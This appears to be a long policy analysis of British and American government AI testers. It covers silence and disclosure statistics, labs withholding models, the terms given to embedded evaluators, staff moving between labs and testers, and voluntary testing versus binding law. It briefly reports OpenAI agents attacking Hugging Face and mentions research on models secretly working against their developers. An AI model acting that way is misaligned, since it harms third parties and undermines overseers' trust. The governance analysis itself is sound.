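Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 300 have the flaw and 700 don't. A tester that publishes 90% of its serious findings reports 270 of the flawed models and stays silent about 30. Readers then hear nothing about 730 models, of which about 4% are flawed, so the tester's silence about a model is quite reassuring. If the tester publishes only 40% of its serious findings, it stays silent about 180 flawed models. Readers then hear nothing about 880 models, of which about 20% are flawed, so silence leaves much of the original 30% risk in place.

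So far, readers have known that the tester examined every model. Now suppose that labs submit half of their flawed models and half of their sound ones, and that nobody reveals which models they submitted.

| Share of serious findings published | Chance of a flaw given silence, if every model is tested | Chance of a flaw given silence, if half are tested and readers can't tell which |
|---|---|---|
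| 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 40% | 20% | 26% |
| None | 30% | 30% |

A tester that reports its findings openly but hides which models it tested is about as uninformative as one that suppresses most of its findings. Publishing a list of the tested models would fix this without revealing any findings. Readers would know that the chance of a problem was 4% for listed models with no reported findings and 30% for unlisted models.

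A lab's refusal to let testers examine a model may itself be evidence that the model is flawed. If labs withheld half of their flawed models and only a tenth of their sound ones, a withheld model would have a 68% chance of being flawed. In practice, labs also refuse for other reasons. Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House, so that refusal was weak evidence about the model. The public could only take it into account because the *Financial Times* had found out about the refusal.

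Real testers also miss flaws. If the tester found 80% of serious flaws and published 90% of those, a tested model with no published flaw would have an 11% chance of having a serious one, instead of 4%. But labs repair some flaws before launch, so the risk to users is lower than these figures. Outsiders cannot calculate the real chance because neither AISI nor CAISI has published the share of serious findings it keeps private.

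### What Parliament can find out

Members of Parliament could learn more than the public does, since AISI is part of a government that answers to them. But no rule appears to require AISI, a lab or a minister to tell Parliament when a lab has refused access. MPs have to ask, and to do that they need some reason to suspect a refusal.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rated AISI's accountability as adequate, defines accountability by three conditions: outsiders can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make the body explain itself, and the forum can impose consequences. AISI's published reports let outsiders observe some of its work. A parliamentary committee can make AISI explain the rest only if the committee can meet with it.

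On 7 September 2026 the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions" to work with Parliament, and asked for a reply by 15 September.

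AISI may have been overwhelmed after changing departments and investigating an incident in its own tests that summer. Byrne did not suggest that any lab had caused the delay. The episode is evidence of weak accountability, which can exist without capture. But Parliament had many questions for AISI at the time, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests six days before Byrne sent his letter.

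### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with continuing "employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

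Both labs also promised that the evaluators could speak freely. Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). These evaluators are private organisations, but their negotiations are better evidence than any public document of what labs want when a tester asks to publish.

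Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both labs had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or carry them to rivals. The labs and evaluators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

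Anthropic responded that familiar evaluators chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators tell readers when it had made large cuts. If so, it was asking for less than it had in the contracts it excerpted a year earlier, which required its written approval.

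On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its assessments. The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). How much this differs from a veto depends on who decides which findings are sensitive and whether METR may tell readers what kind of finding was removed.

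OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and its detailed description of its terms is quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

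A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo could not publish the claim, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm information relevant to Apollo's conclusions.

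Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Even so, the terms describe what the lab can remove and what the tester may say about it. AISI and CAISI have not given readers such a description.

A right to disclose cuts would not expose every kind of influence. In August the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the two groups changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their text after OpenAI commented on it. The groups also stated that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. OpenAI's comments may well have made the report fairer. But readers of a finished text cannot see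 where a sentence has been softened, as they can with a marked redaction.

The labs also decide which evaluators to let in. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what evaluators examine and what becomes public. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. An embedded evaluator about to publish a harsh report therefore has reason to worry that the lab will not let it back in, just as AISI has reason to worry about losing access to the next model.

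## Testers hired from the labs, and labs that hire the testers

A government with a legal right to every new model would still need people who can test them. Many of those people have worked at a frontier lab or could easily get a job at one. Critics use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it examines. They worry that testers will go easy on a former or future employer, even if no lab threatens to withhold a model. Defenders reply that the same people are often the best qualified to find a lab's mistakes.

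### Who runs the testers

Former lab employees led the technical work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in mid-2026. According to AISI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The people in overall charge of AISI have mostly come from elsewhere in government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and was returning there when AISI changed its leadership in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street and helped set up the institute.

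Lab experience has been rarer at the top of CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had been a White House economic adviser. Her head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Neither of the two people who have run the centre since April 2026 came from a lab.

| Person | Post | Earlier work | Later job, if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | AISI chief technology officer | OpenAI | – |
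| Geoffrey Irving | AISI chief scientist, leaving in 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | New non-profit |
| Chris Summerfield | AISI research director | Google DeepMind, Oxford | – |
| Adam Beaumont | AISI interim director until August 2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | AISI director since August 2026 | Government adviser, entrepreneur | – |
| Nate Burnikell | AISI chief strategy officer | Civil service | – |
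| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute until February 2025 | White House | Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director, April to July 2026 | US Department of Energy | Think tank |
| Arvind Raman | CAISI acting director since July 2026 | Purdue University | – |

Leung also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025. It is unclear whether she still advises the prime minister. When Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the UK government announced an AI taskforce and said a prime ministerial adviser on AI would support it, but did not name the adviser. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the press release that launched the taskforce, named its chair and lead minister but did not mention Leung.

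The adviser's job creates a conflict unrelated to OpenAI. Starmer's government wanted Leung to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. So she was helping to promote a technology while her own institute looked for its dangers.

### Shares in the labs

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early. When the government appointed him in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became AISI, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work were Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera.

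Hogarth gave up a large potential gain when he sold his Anthropic shares. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. That is 225 times as much, although later investors would have diluted an early stake. Hogarth, who said he had a mortgage, called the decision far from trivial. If he had kept the shares, a damning report on Claude could have cost him a lot of money.

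Less is public about the other leaders' investments. De Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, which does not name them. Some may sell services to the labs or compete with them. He may also have declared or sold any relevant investments, which a biography would not necessarily mention. There seems to be no public statement like the one about Hogarth for AISI's technical staff, some of whom may have received shares as part of their pay at a lab.

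### From government to Anthropic

At least three people who helped to create or oversee the two testers have since taken jobs at Anthropic.

Kelly left the American institute in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. As director, she had overseen the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nobody has produced evidence that she favoured the company, though the job could be seen as a reward. While she was director, the institute published its tests of a named model from each lab. It has not done so for any American model since.

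The best-documented case is that of Sunak, who announced AISI as prime minister and in 2025 became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, concluded in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward for something he had done in office. He had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular.

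The committee was more worried about Sunak's inside knowledge and contacts. As prime minister he had seen sensitive information on almost everything, though 14 months had passed and the government had changed. With AI regulation under debate around the world, people might also think that Anthropic was buying access to ministers. The committee thought that any contact Sunak made with the government on the company's behalf would unavoidably look like lobbying.

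It therefore told him never to use privileged information from his time in office. It also told him that, for two years after leaving office, he should not lobby the government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for British government work. His advice had to be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic agreed to keep his role separate from its lobbying, and Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

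The two years ran from Sunak's last day as prime minister, not his first day at Anthropic, so only about ten months remained when the committee wrote. The time-limited conditions had expired by September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Nothing suggests that Sunak had any part in that decision, and a separate rule bans MPs from paid lobbying. But if a former minister waits a year before joining a lab, the time-limited conditions will cover only the first year there.

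Readers do not always learn of such ties. When Sunak told The New York Times in 2026 that companies could not be left to mark their own homework, the article described him as the former prime minister who created the institute but did not mention his job at Anthropic. His remark hardly favoured the company, but readers could have weighed it better if they had known he worked there.

Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him in January as also being vice chair of AISI's external advisory board. That September, he joined Anthropic to run its dealings with governments outside North America.

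Clifford planned to keep the ARIA post and step aside whenever a conflict arose, and the business department had formally reviewed this arrangement. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that it lasted five days. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that an MP called it a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as chair, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. It is unclear whether he was still on AISI's advisory board when Anthropic hired him. If he was, an AISI adviser had gone to work for a company that AISI tested, in a job that included negotiating with the UK government.

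Others who left have gone elsewhere. Irving is starting a non-profit research group. Fall went to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, as CSIS (2026) announced in October. AISI's strategy principal, Brigit Goebelbecker, became head of a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (*CAIF Appoints First CEO*). But these are only the announced moves. A researcher who leaves AISI for a lab's safety team may only update an online profile, and there seems to be no public count of such moves.

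### The director CAISI nearly had

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but it chose Fall instead while Burns was still in the hiring process. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

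Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Given the timing, Burns could plausibly have lost the job because he came from Anthropic, although nobody has confirmed this. If so, officials may have worried more about his ties to a company that had opposed the administration than about whether he would be lenient in testing Claude.

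Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering, took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI has had no known lab veteran in charge since April, and in that time it has published no evaluation of a named American model. AISI, which has former OpenAI and DeepMind staff in senior technical posts, has published several. Politics probably explains much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't prove that lab veterans are harmless, but CAISI did not become outspoken when it had none in the top job.

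### Loyalty, ambition and outlook

A career at a lab could influence a tester in several ways, and each would show up differently in the record.

Loyalty to a former employer should make testers gentler with it than with its rivals. AISI's output shows no obvious sign of this. Its chair once owned part of Anthropic, and its harshest report was about an Anthropic model. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and in September AISI published its awkward finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People also leave companies because they are unhappy there. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that market forces constantly push labs to choose speed over caution, and that he had felt uneasy doing safety work that also sped up AI. A tester with that history could easily be harsher on his old employer than someone who had never worked there.

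The hope of a future job is likely to affect how testers treat any lab that might hire them. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so nearly every company AISI tests is a possible employer. Loyalty to a former employer may fade with time, but a job offer matters most to someone who is about to leave. The AISI staff who gave up far higher pay for a "tour of duty" clearly care about something besides money, but some may plan to return to the labs.

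A shared outlook on which risks matter is harder to detect, because it should affect reports on every lab equally, including labs where nobody at AISI has worked. The clearest sign would be tests that nobody thought to run. Kwak's theory that regulators come to see the world as bankers do applies more strongly to people who already shared the industry's view when the government hired them.

In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), written as he prepared to leave the institute, Irving says that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the labs. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks the labs' comparative advantages, their culture and some groupthink confine their safety work to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

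He was writing about AI safety research, not AISI's tests, so he wasn't admitting that the institute had overlooked a danger. But his case shows that an able and well-meaning researcher can bring a lab's assumptions into government without noticing. It also suggests that those assumptions can fade, since he changed his mind while working at AISI.

Testers can also share the labs' outlook without being lenient with them. Many people who have worked at labs are more frightened of AI than ministers are. If a lab's staff are right about which dangers are worst, a tester who agrees with them will test for the right ones.

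### What happened to other inspectors

Researchers have studied revolving doors at many public bodies and found that they sometimes make officials more lenient and sometimes tougher.

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) used survey data from Australian nursing home inspectors to examine whether they had been captured by the industry they had worked in or hoped to join. It separated three attitudes that people usually lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. The three were distinct, so an inspector could sympathise with a struggling home and still mark it down. Having worked in the industry, or hoping to, had only weak effects. This is mildly reassuring about AISI's former lab staff, though labs can offer testers several times their salary and nursing homes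 could not do the same for inspectors.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, employs trial lawyers who often leave for private law firms. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, traces the careers of 336 of these lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measures how tough each case was by, for example, the damages recovered relative to investors' losses and whether the SEC named the chief executive. In general, the lawyers who went on to law firms had been tougher, probably because firms want lawyers who can win, and an SEC lawyer can only show that by winning cases. Lawyers working in Washington were an exception, with some signs of leniency.

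Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among American patent examiners, many of whom later join law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) compares how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Examiners were most lenient in years when the firms were recruiting. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often.

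The results differ partly because the employers wanted different things. An SEC lawyer impresses a law firm by beating it in court, but a patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications mainly annoys its clients. SEC cases are also public and fairly few, whereas an examiner makes many decisions that hardly anyone outside the firm reads.

While looking for flaws, a model tester is in a similar position to the SEC lawyer. Labs pay people to break their models, so an AISI researcher who gets past OpenAI's safeguards in six hours gives OpenAI a good reason to hire her, and she has nothing to gain by trying less hard.

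A researcher deciding what to tell the public is in a position closer to the patent examiner's. Once the lab has the finding, naming its model in a public report adds little to her reputation for skill and may embarrass a future employer. Outsiders will rarely know if she argued for milder wording or for no report at all. The company she criticises would also be the one hiring her, whereas an SEC lawyer usually joins a firm that defends companies like the one she sued. The revolving door is therefore more likely to make AISI withhold public criticism than test less thoroughly. Outsiders could easily confuse the two, since both would result in few public reports.

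The danger is probably greater with senior officials than with the people who run the tests. Anthropic presumably hired Kelly, Clifford and Sunak for their judgement, experience and standing with governments, not to break safeguards. An official hoping for a similar job has more reason to stay on good terms with a lab than to show skill at attacking its products. Senior officials also usually have more say than testers over what a public body publishes.

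### Could governments hire anyone else?

The usual defence of hiring from labs is that few other people have the skills. Testers need to know how to get the most out of a model, how developers build safeguards and where they tend to cut corners, and former insiders have seen this done. Their experience is especially useful because AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, and someone who has trained one can better guess what a lab has left out. Former employees may still owe their old lab confidentiality, but that duty doesn't cover general know-how.

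This defence is stronger for some jobs than for others. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team has broken into some of the best-protected models in the world. Beaumont and Burnikell reached the top of AISI without working at a lab. Knowledge of a lab's methods also goes out of date quickly, so someone who left OpenAI in 2021 has seen little of how it builds models in 2026.

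Governments cannot match the labs' pay. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and Jobsgopublic's 2026 advertisement *Director AISI* offered the institute's next director between £100,000 and £162,500. The institute attracts people partly through its mission and its access to models. Irving also thought he could do more good there than in a lab's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed. Keeping such people is as important as hiring them, because someone who stays for ten years is less likely to be thinking about a job at a lab. In July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. That month Burnham abolished the department AISI belonged to.

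### What rules could fix, and what they would cost

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join a company they dealt with. Suppose an AISI researcher on £145,000 could earn £1 million a year at a lab (the lab salary is invented). A six-month unpaid wait would cost her £500,000 in lost pay, more than she would earn in three years at AISI. If the government paid her AISI salary while she waited, it would spend £72,500 and she would still lose £427,500. Even with 20 such leavers a year, the government would spend £1.45 million, about 2% of AISI's budget. Most of the cost would fall on the researcher, and a sensible applicant would consider that before accepting a job at AISI.

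A six-month ban on joining a lab would protect a good deal of confidential information, because what a tester knows about rivals' unreleased models loses much of its value once those models are on sale. It would do less to stop testers from trying to please a lab they hoped to join, because the job would still be there after the wait. A two-year ban would weaken that motive more, but might drive away many people who planned to test for a few years and then return to a lab. Restrictions like Sunak's, which limit lobbying and the use of privileged information, would deter fewer researchers because they allow the move. They suit officials whom labs hire for their contacts, but change very little for a researcher who joins a lab to build better safeguards.

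Recusal, which means stepping aside from decisions where one has a conflict, adds no salary costs but limits how testers can use their expertise. If Irving had recused himself from every matter involving a former employer, he could not have worked on OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's models. Of the three labs that Narayan said were giving AISI early access, that would have left only Anthropic. Recusal is also sometimes not enough. In a letter about Clifford, published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage this way. Clifford's resignation settled the matter for ARIA but not for AISI.

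AISI could use recusal more narrowly. A former OpenAI engineer could search for flaws in OpenAI's models, where her experience helps most, while colleagues without ties to the company decided what to publish. Staff could also tell AISI as soon as they start discussing a job with a lab and stop working on that lab's models. American law already bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. Such a rule applies when the temptation is probably strongest, and AISI loses a few weeks of one person's work.

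Disclosure is easier still, if governments do it properly. Sovereign AI, another British government AI body, published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), which includes a conflicts declaration for its new managing partner and describes how the body chose her from more than 60 candidates without involving ministers. By contrast, when Clifford was Starmer's adviser, the science department decided not to publish all his interests, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called that a "failure of government".

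AISI and CAISI could publish how many of their staff came from each lab and how many left for each one, without naming junior employees. A reviewer with access to the two bodies' unpublished findings could then repeat Tabakovic and Wollmann's comparison to see whether testers who later joined a lab had been less willing to criticise it in public. With so few labs and testers, collecting enough cases might take years.

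These rules would do little to change an outlook that testers share with the labs. A tester who has sold her shares, declared her interests and promised never to return to OpenAI may still believe what she learned there about which risks are serious. The most direct remedy is to hire people who learned about risk elsewhere, such as in hospitals, banks or the security services, and let them help choose the tests. AISI has recruited widely from intelligence agencies and universities, but it is harder for outsiders to tell how often those recruits overrule the people from the labs.

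## Whether voluntary testing lends labs legitimacy and delays binding rules

Testing could help labs even if the tester had no ties to them and published everything it found. Critics think a lab gains trust when people hear that a government tested its model, whatever the test found, and that governments point to the testing when someone asks why they haven't passed a law.

Voluntary testing could lend labs legitimacy and delay binding rules even if AISI never softens its findings, so its frank reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra do not answer this objection. The reports may even strengthen it, because a lab gains more from mentioning AISI if people respect the institute.

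### What a lab gains from being tested

Labs mention government tests in system cards and announcements. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* relayed OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 announcements to readers of the law firm Burges Salmon. In October 2026 MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

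This is not improper, and the 2025 accounts included some embarrassing details, such as how often CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent had worked. Mentioning a test is more questionable when the public is not told what it found. In January 2026 an MP took it as known that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models AISI had received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI's blog had no post about Gemini 3 either, so Google could get credit for submitting the model even though the blog's readers could not see how it had performed.

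Ministers were more open when disclosure helped them. A minister opened the Lords debate of 16 June 2026 on AI and national security by saying that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable before release. The MP's question in January had also concerned models already on sale, so commercial secrecy doesn't explain the difference well.

Later in the debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this. She answered that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves. Neither speaker mentioned that Anthropic may have repaired some of the flaws by then. But the minister was citing the fact that AISI had tested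 the models to reassure peers who had just heard an alarming account of the results.

In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Narayan similarly said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's work "shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI".

The government says AISI does not certify any system as safe, but people who hear about a test from a lab or a minister may never see that disclaimer. Even well-informed admirers describe the tests as if models had to pass them. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) compares them to crash-testing a car or trialling a drug, though AISI cannot block the release of a model that fails.

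### Do people read "tested" as "safe"?

Voluntary testing plausibly lends labs legitimacy, but critics seem not to have produced a survey or experiment that shows it. The polls in this debate mostly measure support for AI regulation. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, cites British polling that gave independent regulators a net favourability of +26 and AI companies −24. This suggests that a distrusted lab could benefit from association with a trusted public body. But AISI is not a regulator, and many of the people polled had probably never heard of it.

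Researchers could fairly easily test the critics' claim that a bare mention of AISI testing creates trust. They could show three groups the same description of an AI product, tell the second group that AISI had tested it, and tell the third group the same thing but add AISI's disclaimer. If the second group rated the product much safer than the first did, the critics would be right. The third group's ratings would show whether the disclaimer removes that trust.

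Some extra trust would be justified, because labs fix some of the flaws that testers find. Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and compare what happens to 1,000 models under different kinds of testing. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of test | Share of flaws found | Share of those repaired | Models released with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 300 |
| Full test, responsive lab | 80% | 75% | 120 |
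| Rushed test, responsive lab | 20% | 75% | 255 |
| Full test, lab ignores the findings | 80% | 0% | 300 |

If customers know that a lab submitted its model to a full test and acted on the findings, they should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to 12%. After a rushed test, the chance is still about 26%, and if the lab ignored the findings, the test has made the model no safer. The lab can truthfully say "tested by AISI" in all three cases, so it can get as much credit for a poor test as for a good one. The critics' claim is still too strong if it means that being tested should never raise trust.

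Ritchie points out that a lab might also face negligence claims if AISI warns it about a risk that later causes harm. This could eventually make labs less willing to submit their models, but in the meantime it gives them a reason to act on AISI's warnings.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

The second part of the argument is that voluntary testing delays binding rules. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and it repeated the promise after winning the election. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on proposals. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, but this was a smaller change than it sounds, because the stated aim was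 to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers.

By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced such a bill. When MPs and peers asked about the risks in the meantime, ministers often talked about AISI. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept to the safety commitments the company made at the Seoul summit. The government's answer, *Google* (Clark, 2025), was that it expected companies to stand by their agreements and that AISI was discussing them with all the major developers.

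The clearest case of offering testing in place of law came in February 2026. In evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that Britain approves medicines before sale but has no such system for AI. Narayan replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, and that AISI assessed models beforehand and helped developers reduce the risks. He thought this combination was an appropriate starting point. When Chi Onwurah asked about putting AISI on a statutory footing, as the government had once planned, he said he had seen no reason to think that changing its design would improve its access.

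In May, according to the transcript carried by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Narayan that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal and that talks on further policy were continuing. xAI is not among the labs known to have a British agreement, and AISI concentrates on security risks, so the images do not show that its tests failed. But they do show that a minister's praise for AISI gives the public little information about risks AISI doesn't test for or labs that don't take part.

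### Narayan's defence of the voluntary system

Narayan gave his fullest defence on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory for Britain to rely on the "good graces of the Americans". Narayan said that the important thing was for Britain to examine models before release and reduce their risks, and that legislation was only one possible way to achieve this.

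He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the US had used a law to obtain models before release, and that Britain was the only country outside the US that could examine the unreleased models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that the labs cooperated because the British government had built a skilled institute, and that anyone who wanted to replace this system therefore had to explain why a different one would do better. He added that he was "not at all ruling out" putting testing on a statutory footing at some point.

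The first fact is weak evidence, because few countries had tried to get models by law. His second point was stronger, since Britain did have unusual access. Maynard objected that AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of a fuller set of tests. But he accepted that Britain could not stop a model's release, and described its ability to examine models as "very tenuous".

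Narayan rested his case on the outcome, which also gave critics a fair way to judge it. If labs stopped supplying models, the voluntary system would lose its main justification. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI had regained access by mid-October, so Narayan could say the system had recovered, but in July he had given no reason to expect it to keep working.

### From September to December 2026

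Calls for a law grew that autumn, and ministers gave mixed answers. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. At Labour's conference he argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on copied material without permission may be sued, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also applies only to AI built in Britain, and the labs that AISI tests can train their models in America.

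In mid-October the government moved towards compulsory powers. It proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

Burnham promised on 30 November to pass that bill, but he proposed no separate law on frontier AI. He wanted countries to agree on four safeguards, including that independent experts be able to check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office said he would seek this agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation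 at home. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that principles are not laws.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further than Narayan had in July. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

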